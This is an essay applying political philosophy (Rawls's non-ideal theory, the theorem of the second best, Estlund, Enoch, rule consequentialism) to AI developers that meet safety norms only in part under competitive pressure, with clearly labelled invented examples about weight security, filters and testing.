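# Partial Compliance with AI Safety Norms under Competitive Pressure

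## The question and the ideas it rests on

A company that builds artificial intelligence partially complies with a safety norm when it accepts a standard for limiting the dangers of its systems but meets only some of it. Competition is one common reason. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that the company could otherwise use to keep up with its rivals. So a developer may believe in a standard and be able to meet much of it, but see no way to meet all of it without falling behind. The question is whether the standard still has authority over that developer and, if so, how strict a promise the developer should make to the public.

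A recent decision by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an indication of how much ground a developer can lose to competitors by taking safety precautions. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are often only a few months apart and the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. These are Amodei's own estimates, and he gave them while calling for legislation that would also bind his competitors, so he had some reason to emphasize how much ground a delay loses.

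The safety gained from that money and time is harder to estimate. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, some amount of compliance reduces the danger, whereas none could if the chance were fixed. It doesn't follow that half the safeguards bring half the benefit.

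### Norms, commitments and frameworks

A safety norm is a standard for how AI developers should limit the risks they impose, whether or not anyone has pledged to follow it. A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to follow such a norm. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The underlying norm is that nobody should train or deploy such models without such safeguards, so a company can violate it without ever having made the commitment.

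A company's commitment can also be weaker than the norm it recommends. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table with one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. For models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, either through use of the developer's products or through theft of the model. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has defined. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify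 the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share proposals for detecting them with policymakers. The table shows the gap between Anthropic's commitment and the norm, but the company may do more than it has pledged.

Many safety norms are heuristic principles, simple rules that people adopt because they tend to give good results, even if they aren't right in every case. One example is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. The company will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but a company needs to draw the line somewhere, and it does better to draw it before it has a model that tempts it to move the line. Since such a rule is justified by its results, it is fair to ask whether a developer who follows it only partway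 gets all, some or none of them.

Developers set out many of their commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links the capabilities of a company's models to the safeguards the company will apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published theirs by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

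Under a typical framework, the company names an ability that would be dangerous in a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models during training and before release. When a model reaches the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and restricts what users can do with it. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops. OpenAI has two such thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. Safeguards must be in place before release for a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical.

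All twelve companies in the survey describe safeguards for released models and provide for revising their framework later. Nine state conditions under which they would halt a release, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development. A third of the companies therefore kept the right to revise their framework without naming any circumstance in which they would stop development. The count covers the frameworks' wording rather than the companies' conduct, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, though each company still decides much of what its own framework demands.

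### Two kinds of partial compliance

"Partial compliance" can mean two things. An agent may do only part of what a norm requires, like a laboratory that guards its model weights against outsiders but lets any employee copy them. Or only some of the agents subject to a norm may follow it, as when three laboratories out of five run a safety test and two don't. Either can happen without the other, since five laboratories might all do half of what a norm requires, or one might do all of it while the other four do nothing.

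Competition connects the two. Suppose that five companies accept a norm of spending six weeks on security before every large training run. If all five comply, each loses six weeks but they keep their relative positions. If four skip the work, the fifth falls six weeks behind them, so it may decide to spend only three weeks on security. One agent's shortfall would then result from the shortfalls of others. It would also put any other company considering full compliance at a slightly greater disadvantage, since one more competitor would be moving faster than the norm allows.

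Some norms don't have this problem. Publishing test results takes little time, and the burden is about the same whatever rivals do, unless the results embarrass the company. The problem is worst for norms that slow a company down, such as holding back a dangerous model until it is safe.

The example also shows how loosely people use the word "cannot". The fifth company can spend six weeks on security, but it would lose its place. Anthropic did put off its training run in 2026, so the delay was possible, though hard because of what the company stood to lose by waiting. A developer that says it cannot follow a norm may be giving any of three very different excuses: that nobody knows how to do what the norm requires, that doing it would ruin the company, or only that the company would be second for a while.

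### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have studied the general problem for half a century. Their vocabulary comes from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition), which is about the principles that a perfectly just society would follow. Rawls assumed that everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. He called this strict compliance, though later writers usually call it full compliance. He contrasted it with partial compliance theory, which studies how to deal with injustice and covers topics such as punishment, just war, civil disobedience and compensation for past wrongs. Rawls admitted that these are the urgent problems people face in everyday life, but he began with the ideal case because he believed it gave the only basis for understanding them systematically.

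Later in the book, Rawls raises a difficulty for his own approach. People choose the principles of justice on the assumption that nearly everyone will comply with them. Where that assumption fails, he writes, the principles may "no longer hold". He gives no systematic answer, but he suggests keeping the ideal as an aim, judging existing institutions by how far they depart from it without sufficient reason, and removing injustices as far as circumstances permit, beginning with the worst. He calls this extremely rough because it relies largely on intuition to measure the departures.

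The same difficulty arises for AI safety. A norm of waiting until a model is safe clearly makes sense if every developer waits, but it is unclear whether the norm requires one developer to wait when the others won't. Only the distinction carries over from Rawls, not his answers, because he was writing about the basic institutions of a society and warned that his principles might not suit private associations, such as companies.

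Rawls also divided non-ideal theory into two parts, one about adjusting to natural limits and historical accidents and the other about responding to injustice. The philosopher A. John Simmons similarly distinguished unfortunate from deliberate noncompliance, a distinction that *First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* (2014) takes up. A developer's noncompliance is unfortunate if no one yet knows how to protect a model from a determined government, and deliberate if the developer would rather spend the money on something else. Competitive pressure doesn't fit neatly into either category. To a single developer, its rivals' haste is a fact to plan around, but those rivals are choosing to hurry, and they may see the first developer's haste the same way.

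*First steps* adds that strict compliance was only one of Rawls's idealising assumptions. He also assumed that people could establish basic liberties if they had the political will and, more fundamentally, that they are able and willing to cooperate at all. The paper keeps the name "Partial-Compliance Theory" for cases where those two assumptions hold and people simply don't comply. By analogy, AI development would be such a case only if developers who all wanted full safety could achieve it. They may not be able to. Anthropic lists "unsolved technical problems" among the things it hopes to work on to bring the industry up to its recommendations, so some of the shortfall might remain even if everyone were willing.

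*Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini, 2012) separates three meanings of "ideal" versus "non-ideal" that participants in the debate had not kept apart. The first, full versus partial compliance, comes from Rawls and concerns what people owe when others do their part and what they owe when others don't. The second, utopian versus realistic theory, concerns how far facts about human beings and their politics should limit the principles themselves. The third, end-state versus transitional theory, concerns whether philosophers should describe the perfect goal or look for improvements on the present.

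The contrast between full and partial compliance matters most here, because a developer's difficulty under competitive pressure comes from its rivals doing less. This raises the problem of fair shares. An agent's fair share is what it would have to do if everyone else also complied.

The contrast between end-state and transitional theory matters nearly as much. Valentini reports an exchange between Simmons and the economist Amartya Sen. Sen argued that people can recognise an improvement in justice without a picture of perfect justice, just as they can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of the tallest on Earth. Simmons accepted the point about mountains but replied that if the aim is to reach the highest peak, climbing the taller of two small ones is a gain only if it lies on a path that leads there. Similarly, three weeks of security work may well be better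 than none, but that does not settle whether it brings six weeks any closer or persuades everyone that three is enough.

Realism matters here mainly in deciding what developers can be expected to do, and Valentini warns that it can hide people's failures. If justice required the wealthy to give away 60% of their income, they would probably ignore the demand. A theorist who took their selfishness as given might ask for 1% instead and have some hope of getting it, but the smaller figure would hide how far they fall short. She concludes that the right amount of realism depends on the question: a standard for measuring failure should not be lowered to allow for people's bad conduct, while advice that is meant to work has to allow for it. AI developers need both, because a norm designed for companies that are rushing is poorly suited to judging whether they should rush.

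### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer's shortfall also looks larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a developer's systems. Marginal risk is the risk those systems add beyond what other developers' systems would cause anyway. Suppose one company already sells a model that would help a terrorist make a weapon, and a second company releases one that is just as helpful. The second model's absolute risk is high, but its marginal risk may be close to zero because the terrorist could already get the same help from the first.

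Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The difficulty is that if two companies release equally dangerous models, each can point to the other's and call its own contribution small. Both may be right about their marginal risk while the public still faces the whole danger. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals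 did. The company gave up that pledge in February 2026 because of what GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a collective action problem.

### An invented example

Companies don't publish the figures needed to compare these courses of action, so the following case and all its numbers are invented. Developer A is careful and developer C is less careful. They compete to have the most capable AI systems, and whichever leads determines the risk of catastrophe for the year. A can comply with its safety norm fully, partly or not at all.

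| Who leads | What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe that year |
|---|---|---|
| A | complies fully | 0.1% |
| A | complies in part | 0.8% |
| A | uses no safeguards | 2% |
| C | acts in its usual way | 3% |

Each figure is conditional on who is in the lead. The table does not show how likely A is to lose the lead if it complies fully, or how much of that risk it would avoid by complying partially.

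## When meeting part of a standard helps, and when it does not

The table above assumes that developer A is safer when it complies in part than when it uses no safeguards. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that full compliance is safest. The claim that coming closer to full compliance always makes things better is called the approximation thesis, and a medical case from Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* refutes it. A doctor prescribes a patient two pills. Pill A suppresses a critical heart condition, and pill B relieves pill A's debilitating side effects. Taking both is best, but if pill B is out of stock, taking pill A alone may be a bad idea, even though it is closer to the prescription than taking neither.

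A single counterexample disproves a claim that something always happens. It is harder to determine how often the thesis fails and whether anyone can predict when it will.

### The theorem of the second best

The best-known argument against approximation comes from economics. Economists had proved that perfectly competitive markets are efficient under demanding assumptions, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Real economies don't meet those assumptions, and in 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that bringing each market as close to perfect competition as possible can then be a mistake.

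Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the proof in a form that applies outside economics too. It starts with something to maximise, F, which depends on several variables, and a constraint, G = 0, which limits how much of each variable one can have at once. In the economic version, the variables are amounts of goods, F is social welfare and G describes what the economy can produce. At the best point, every good i must satisfy a condition that compares it with a reference good n:

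Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

Fᵢ is the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ is the resources needed to produce that extra amount. The left side is the rate at which people could swap the two goods without losing welfare, and the right side is the rate at which producers can switch from one to the other. If the two rates differed, the economy could raise welfare by making more of one good and less of the other.

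Now suppose that a monopoly holds the price of good 1 above its cost, so that good 1 cannot meet its condition. That adds a second constraint, where k is any number except 1:

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ

Maximising F again under both constraints gives a new condition for each of the other goods:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = cᵢ × Gᵢ / Gₙ

The correction cᵢ depends on the interaction between good i and the blocked condition. It is sure to equal 1 only if the goods are separable, which roughly means that the amount of one doesn't affect the value or cost of another. Otherwise, the best available outcome usually departs from conditions that the economy could still meet.

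Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls a tariff example, given here with drinks in place of his letters. A country brews beer and imports tea and coffee at fixed world prices. Ideally it would have no tariffs, but the government cannot remove the one on coffee. If people treat the three drinks as substitutes, abolishing the tariff on tea would draw them away from coffee, which they already drink too little of, so the best tariff on tea is above zero but lower than the one on coffee. If the country imported sugar for the coffee instead of tea, the best policy would be to subsidise the sugar. If it instead imported salted nuts to go with the beer, the best tariff on the nuts would be higher than the one on coffee.

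This theorem establishes only that the other optimum conditions need not hold, but it is easy to read more into it. Lipsey and Lancaster themselves wrote that the second-best outcome is achieved "only by departing from all other optimum conditions" (quoted in Wiens, 2015, *Assessing Ideal Theories*). They also wrote, more cautiously, that the other conditions are in general no longer desirable, and the proof supports this cautious version. Hammerton and Patra criticise the philosophers Robert Goodin and Geoffrey Brennan for crediting the theorem with more than it establishes.

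The theorem is also about the best available option, whereas a developer that cannot comply fully may only want to know whether partial compliance is better than doing nothing. Abolishing the tariff on tea could fall short of the best policy and still improve on a very high tariff. Lipsey and Lancaster did conclude that nobody can tell, without examining the case, whether a step towards the ideal makes things better. But that doesn't mean such steps are usually useless. Half a century later, Lipsey still denied that there were general rules for piecemeal improvements, but thought economists could find improvements case by case, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement.

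### From markets to political ideals

Goodin brought the idea into political philosophy with an example about cars, which Wiens quotes. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford matches the ideal in two of three respects and a one-year-old black Mercedes matches it in none, yet you may well prefer the Mercedes. Goodin thought the same could happen with political ideals. We would like to have liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity together, but we might be able to achieve the first three together only in severe poverty. He concluded that the values stay the same and only the prescriptions for realising them have to change with circumstances.

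Wiens argues that the theorem applies more widely than Goodin allowed, because it can also apply to principles about how to balance values. But he thinks fewer obstacles trigger it than philosophers assume. He imagines judging societies by multiplying their scores for freedom, equality and security, where more equality or security reduces freedom. In the ideal society, freedom is about 0.67 and the other two are about 0.76 each. If something caps equality at 0.6, the best response, as one would expect, is to keep freedom the same and raise security to 0.96. But if something distorts the balance between freedom and security, the best society surprisingly also departs from the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even though nothing prevents it from keeping that balance.

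The capped case is more useful for AI developers. A company that cannot meet one part of a safety norm may have reason to exceed the norm's other requirements rather than just meet them. In Wiens's formula, the extra security fully makes up for the lost equality. Real safeguards are unlikely to substitute for each other so well.

Hammerton and Patra doubt that the theorem is the right tool for most of these cases, because it requires quantities that vary smoothly, which excludes features such as the colour of a car. They think the philosopher David Estlund improved on it by describing the error without calculus, as the assumption that if a set of features is good, having more of them is always better than having fewer. But they reject his account too, partly because it leaves out features that come in degrees and partly because it treats approximation as a strict deduction. In their own account,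 people compare options by how similar they are in the features that seem to matter, which is often a reasonable rule of thumb. For example, someone who doesn't know how the art market sets prices can still make a decent guess at the price of a Van Gogh from what similar paintings sold for, though they wouldn't need the comparison if they knew exactly how the prices arose.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the achievable option closest to the ideal is plausibly the best one if we describe the options by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better. On that view, the mistake is to measure closeness by other features. For example, a company that counts its safeguards can come closer to full compliance without making anyone safer. Measuring the harm it prevents would avoid this problem, but is much harder to do.

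### How protection depends on compliance

Sometimes meeting one part of a standard helps even when the other parts are not met. Hammerton and Patra give the example of a patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes, who needs a rub for the ankle and drops for the eyes. If the pharmacy has only the drops, they still help. Similarly, a company that can stop its model from helping with biological weapons, but not yet from helping with cyberattacks, has still made biological attacks harder.

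In other cases partial compliance achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a government adds $1,000 to the pension of anyone who pays in at least $1,000. Someone who pays in $900 gets no government money. If the government matched every dollar instead, $900 would be almost as good as $1,000. The saver can't tell how much worse $900 is than $1,000 without knowing the policy.

The threshold can also depend on how many others comply. Valentini imagines Jason, who could help free an unjustly sentenced activist if enough people joined him in protest, but nobody else intends to come. Protesting alone would achieve nothing and make people hostile to him, so it isn't obvious that he still ought to do it. An agreement among AI companies to keep a dangerous technique secret has the same structure, since it protects very little once one company publishes the technique.

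Meeting part of a security standard sometimes does not help, because an attacker can exploit the part left unmet. Suppose a thief can steal a company's model by hacking its network, bribing an employee or going through a supplier. In this invented example, each route succeeds 30% of the time if unsecured and 3% if secured. If the company secures two routes, a thief who picks one at random succeeds (3% + 3% + 30%) / 3 = 12% of the time. A thief who finds the unsecured route still succeeds 30% of the time, the same as if the company had secured none.

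| Routes closed | Thief picks one at random | Thief finds an open route | Thief tries all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| One | 21% | 30% | 52% |
| Two | 12% | 30% | 34% |
| Three | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the three attempts are independent and that a failed attempt doesn't raise the alarm. For the same work by the company, closing two routes brings two-thirds of the benefit of closing all three if the thief picks at random, a little over half if he tries every route, and none if he knows which route is still open. Closing the last route lowers the chance of theft by 9 percentage points against the random thief and 27 against the well-informed one. A company that expects well-informed thieves therefore has the strongest reason to continue when only one route is left, though it might feel by then that it has done most of the work.

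Finally, partial compliance can do harm, as pill A does without pill B. In AI safety, the most likely cause is false assurance, in which people overestimate how well a safeguard protects them and so take a risk they would otherwise avoid. For example, a new model might have a 20% chance of being able to help someone build a weapon. If the company developing it did no tests, it would release the model with filters, as a precaution, that stop nine in ten attempts at misuse. Suppose that it instead runs a hurried test that catches only half of dangerous models and never fails a harmless one. The company holds the model back if it fails and releases it without filters if it passes.

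With the filters and no test, the expected harm is 20% × 1/10, or 2% of the harm an unfiltered dangerous model would do. With the hurried test and no filters, it is 20% × 1/2, or 10%. By testing, the company has made the expected harm five times as high. The test gave some information, since a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 11%, but the company mistakenly treated 11% as zero.

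### A test of substantive difference

Partial compliance makes a substantive difference if it really reduces the harm that the norm exists to prevent, compared with ignoring the norm and net of side effects. One can write this as a sum:

D = H(none) − H(part) − S

H(none) is the expected harm if the developer ignores the norm. H(part) is the expected harm given what the developer actually does, counting only direct effects. S is the harm that partial compliance causes indirectly, minus any indirect benefit. The difference, D, is substantive if there is good evidence that it is above zero by more than a trivial amount. Whether it is large enough to justify the cost is a separate question.

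The baseline, H(none), is easy to get wrong. It should reflect what the same company would have done without the norm. A company can't measure the effect of its own compliance by comparing itself with a rival that has no security at all, which will make it look good, or with full compliance, which will make it look bad. Without the norm, it would probably still have closed some routes to protect its trade secrets. If it would have closed the same two for commercial reasons, the norm hasn't yet made any difference.

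Expected harm is the right measure because a company can come closer to a standard in one way and move further from it in another. Moen (2022) explains in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role* that anyone who ranks societies by their distance from perfect justice faces this problem and has to decide how much each dimension counts. If one developer has excellent security and poor filters and another has the reverse, no one can say which is more compliant without weighing theft against misuse. Even the chance of theft is only a stand-in for harm, since stealing a weak model does less damage than stealing a powerful one.

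The side effects include false assurance, harm to honest users whom a safeguard obstructs and, if the safeguard slows the company down, any danger from a less careful rival taking its place. These can cancel a real gain. For example, closing two routes cuts the random thief's chances from 30% to 12%, but if the company then feels secure enough to keep three equally dangerous models instead of one, and each attracts such a thief, the expected number of thefts rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

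The evidence has to address what determines the size of the effect. In the three-route case, that is the chance, q, that the thief finds the open route. Closing the other two routes lowers the risk by 18 × (1 − q) percentage points, which could be anything from zero to 18. The company can learn something about q by paying skilled people to attempt a theft, but not by counting the routes it has closed.

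Often there won't be good evidence either way. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that in such cases policymakers should stick to the ideal rules they can still follow. He reasoned that the damage grows faster the further one departs from a rule, so departing in the wrong direction does more harm than departing in the right direction does good. Lipsey rejected this argument in 2007 and again in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012). His 2007 paper gives a tax example in which the damage grows more slowly beyond a certain point, which can reverse Ng's conclusion. For AI developers, keeping the remaining safeguards seems a sensible default when there is no reason to think that they depend on the missing one. But Ng's argument is weak support for a claim that those safeguards make a substantive difference.

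### Filters, security, tests and reports

A misuse filter screens users' requests and a model's answers, and blocks dangerous material. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts. Someone who tries once and gives up has a 10% chance of success, so even an imperfect filter prevents most casual misuse. Someone who makes twenty independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. If the company also closes an account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to 27%, provided the person cannot open another account. The ban needs the filter to trigger it, and the filter alone does little to stop persistent people, so it makes more sense to judge the two together than to give partial credit for either.

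The protection that partial security gives model weights also depends on who is attacking. Measures that stop ordinary criminals may be useless against a government that can find the remaining gap. A company that falls short of the security Anthropic recommends for the industry could therefore meaningfully reduce the threat from criminals without reducing the threat from governments, and it should say which threat its measures address. Theft is also hard to undo because a thief can copy the weights, so closing the gap afterward doesn't recover them.

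Testing before release reduces harm only if the results can change what the company does. Some of the frameworks in METR's survey include no conditions that would halt a release. A company that would release its model regardless of the results might still use them to choose better filters. If it wouldn't do that either, D is at best zero. Short tests can be worthwhile if the company treats a pass as weak evidence and keeps its other safeguards. It can find out how weak the evidence is by running the test on models known to have the dangerous ability and counting how many the test catches.

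Public reporting works by letting readers act on what they learn. Researchers can spot errors, customers can switch products and regulators can intervene, but only if the report has enough detail for them to check its claims. A report that lists the tests a model passed and omits those it failed may be worse than no report, because it falsely reassures readers.

More detail isn't always better, though. If the company has closed all three routes to its model, it can publish the full list without helping a thief, who has a 3% chance of success by any route. If it has closed only two, he can learn from the list which one is still open, which raises his chance from 12%, if he had chosen at random, to 30%. Full disclosure and full security are both good norms, and the company can still disclose everything. But because it has failed to meet the security norm, meeting the disclosure norm could now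 do harm, much as abolishing the tariff on tea could when the tariff on coffee remained. This argument is also convenient for a company that wants to hide its failures. The company could instead give the full list in confidence to a regulator or an outside auditor, who could check its security without the thief reading the results.

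## Whether a principle keeps its authority when it cannot be met in full

A company that can secure only two of the three routes to its model might conclude that the security norm wasn't meant for companies in its position, and drop it. There is a simple argument against doing so. It applies to heuristic principles, the rules that people adopt for their results:

1. What justifies a heuristic principle is the results of trying to follow it.
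2. Trying to follow it and partly failing gives better results than not trying.
3. No other principle available to the agent would give better results.
4. So the agent still has good reason to follow the principle, even if it can't meet it in full.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Each premise is true of some safety norms and false of others.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is about trying because nobody can simply choose to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) makes a related distinction between complying with a rule and accepting it. Apart from its effect on compliance, accepting a rule can reassure other people, but learning the rule takes effort. For example, a company that accepts a norm of pausing when a model looks dangerous may hire better testers and make its rivals less anxious, even if it never has to pause.

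The encyclopedia also gives four reasons why people usually do better by following rules than by working out the best action each time. They often don't know the consequences. Finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. And other people may not trust someone who breaks promises whenever doing so seems to bring better results, though some philosophers deny that trust would break down. An AI developer in a race is hurried and biased in its own favour, so it has more reason than most to rely on rules.

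But some safety norms may not be heuristic principles. If a company shouldn't lie about its test results because lying wrongs the people it deceives, then the norm doesn't depend on what trying to be honest achieves. The argument can't support such a norm, so the norm's authority has to come from somewhere else.

The second premise holds only where partial compliance makes a substantive difference, and the hurried safety test described earlier did more harm than good. *Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2014) gives a simpler case. A doctor ought to cut a patient open and sew the patient up again, but he ought not to cut if he isn't going to sew. Similarly, a company might plan to test whether its model can design a dangerous virus and then lock the results away. If it isn't going to lock them away, it may do better not to run the test.

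Even where the second premise is true, it shows only that some effort is better than none. A company that does a tenth of what a norm requires may still do some good. If so, it has a reason to keep the norm, but no reason to think that a tenth is enough.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, since a principle can be much better than nothing and still be worse than an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two moral codes. Once people have accepted them, the simpler code, A, is worth n, and the more demanding one, B, is worth n + 5. But getting people to accept a code reduces its net value, by 1 for A and 7 for B, so A is better overall, at n − 1 against n − 2. A strict safety norm could likewise be worse than a modest one if developers put more effort into fighting it than into following it. But people who miss a hard target sometimes achieve more than people who hit an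 easy one. How high to set the target is a question about commitments that the argument doesn't resolve.

### Impossible, too costly or unwilling

The argument assumes that the agent can't meet the principle in full. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If they are right, a company has no duty to use a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. But this reasoning doesn't excuse developers from doing what they are able but very unlikely to do.

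Estlund argues that a moral standard can be correct even if everyone knows that people will never meet it. He calls such standards hopeless, and thinks the fault lies with the people. His reason is that an action can be extremely improbable without being difficult, let alone impossible. For example, he will almost certainly never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but he could easily do it. Standards that require more sacrifice than morality can demand are false by definition. He calls these harsh, but doesn't say how much sacrifice is too much.

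He also leaves open whether impossibility cancels a standard entirely. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there might be things we can't do but ought to do if we could. Protecting a model from a determined government may be one of them. A company has no duty to do this while it can't, but it does have a reason to work on the problem.

When a single company says it can't follow a norm because it would fall behind, it may mean that the norm demands too much, since it could follow the norm and accept the loss. That objection is usually made against duties to help, such as a duty to give nearly all one's money to strangers. It is harder to make against a duty not to endanger people. We wouldn't let a factory dump poison in a river even if its competitors did and proper disposal would ruin it. If the company could bear the loss but prefers not to, it is unwilling, and on Estlund's view its unwillingness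 doesn't cancel the requirement.

The company might also mean that the world would be worse off if it fell behind, because someone less careful would lead. This is a claim that following the norm would have bad results, not a claim about the company's abilities or sacrifice, so it needs evidence about what the rivals would do.

The complaint about falling behind makes little sense for the companies as a group, because they would keep their relative positions if they all waited. Their revenue and their customers' benefits would come later, but those are ordinary drawbacks of caution. The obstacle is that some companies are unwilling to wait. Estlund gives the example of a rule against nepotism in government hiring. Every official can follow the rule, and it doesn't require anyone to make all the others follow it, which nobody can do. Similarly, a norm that all developers should wait isn't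 impossible to meet merely because no developer can make the others wait.

Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accepts that an agent's own unwillingness is no excuse but points out that it can change what other agents should do. He discusses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a manuscript for a journal. The professor ought to accept and do it on time, but he knows that if he accepts he will put it off and cause everyone trouble. Given that, he should decline, though he still ought to have accepted and done the work. Enoch adds an assistant who decides for him. The assistant should also decline, but unlike the professor he has done nothing wrong, because the professor's laziness is just one of the facts the assistant has to deal with.

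So it matters who is failing to comply and whose duty is in question. A developer can't excuse itself by predicting that it will rush, but its rivals' rushing is part of its situation and may change what it ought to do. Enoch adds that people also belong to groups with duties of their own, which complicates these cases. A developer with a large lead has to decide how to respond to the industry, but its own conduct is a large part of what the industry does, so it can't treat the race entirely as other people's behaviour.

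Refusing to comply with a duty doesn't normally excuse an agent from it, but Enoch mentions an odd exception that is important for AI companies. Some norms are written so that one agent's duty depends on others doing theirs. If that agent announces that it won't comply, the others may stop too, and then its own duty may disappear. Suppose that each of two developers promises to wait only if the other does. Either can end both obligations by refusing to wait, and then truthfully say that its rival isn't waiting.

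The professor's case also suggests that an agent who won't comply fully should sometimes do less rather than try harder and fail. Estlund distinguishes aspirational theory, which is about what people ought to do, from concessive theory, which is about what they should do given that they won't do all of it. Concessive requirements aren't always easier to accept, since the professor has to give up the task. A company that knows it won't finish the safeguards for a new model should perhaps not start training it, unless a worse company would build one instead.

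### Three accounts of why rules bind

How much authority a half-met rule keeps also depends on why rules have authority. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the critical level, people work out which rules and habits would have the best results. At the intuitive level, where they make most decisions, they follow those rules without recalculating. For Hare, an act is still right because of its results, and the rules are a reliable way for imperfect people to get good ones.

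The central argument fits Hare's account well. A company that can do only half of what a rule requires should normally keep doing that half, because the reasons for not trusting its own calculations still apply. If it has really done the best it could, it has done nothing wrong. But the best rule may differ between agents, so a company could conclude that it needs an easier rule than its rivals. It would be wise to reach that conclusion before a race gets close, since a company that does its critical thinking in the middle of one is likely to decide that it deserves an exception. A more basic objection is that judging acts by their results permits too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that on the usual version of this theory, even a murder isn't wrong if it produces slightly more good than any alternative. By the same reasoning, lying about a safety test wouldn't be wrong if the lie did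 slightly more good than the truth.

According to Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people accepted it. Hooker takes this majority to be about 90%. He doesn't assume 100% because a code for a world where everyone behaved well would not need rules about punishment, and so would give no guidance on dealing with people who behave badly.

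On this view, the code still applies to the minority of developers who don't follow it, and they are mistaken not to. Following half of a rule doesn't make it right to break the other half, even if it does some good. The code could include a second rule for developers who can't do everything, but Hooker's theory gives reasons to keep such exceptions few. A rule with many exceptions is hard to learn, tempts people to believe that one of them applies, and makes others less confident that anyone will follow it. "Unless a competitor is ahead" would be an especially tempting exception, since almost every developer is behind a competitor in some respect.

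The 90% figure doesn't transfer easily to an industry with a few leading companies. With five developers, either all of them accept a norm or at most 80% do. As the philosopher Holly Smith pointed out, it also matters what the others accept instead. If four developers are careful, it makes a big difference whether the fifth is slightly less careful or ignores safety. Michael Ridge has proposed judging rules by their expected value at every level of acceptance, and Hooker and Fletcher debate this version in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*. It is attractive for AI because a norm that works well with five followers and terribly with two is risky to choose when nobody knows how many there will be.

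There can still be good reason to assume full compliance. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, argues that members of a genuinely cooperative scheme can demand that the others follow its rules, so those rules have to be worked out on the assumption that everyone will. Speed limits and workplace safety regulations are different, and the people who write them should expect some violations. Some AI safety norms are of the first kind and some are of the second. If developers agree to slow down together, each can demand that the others do so, and a company that cheats still owes them full compliance. People who write rules for protecting models from theft should instead expect that a careless employee may leave a door open.

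On a third account, some rules are constraints, which hold whatever the results. A rule against exposing people to serious danger without their agreement might be one. If a company endangers a thousand people instead of two thousand, the outcome is better, but the company still cannot justify endangering the thousand. And because a constraint forbids something, it is rarely impossible to obey. A company that cannot make its model safe can nearly always decide not to build it.

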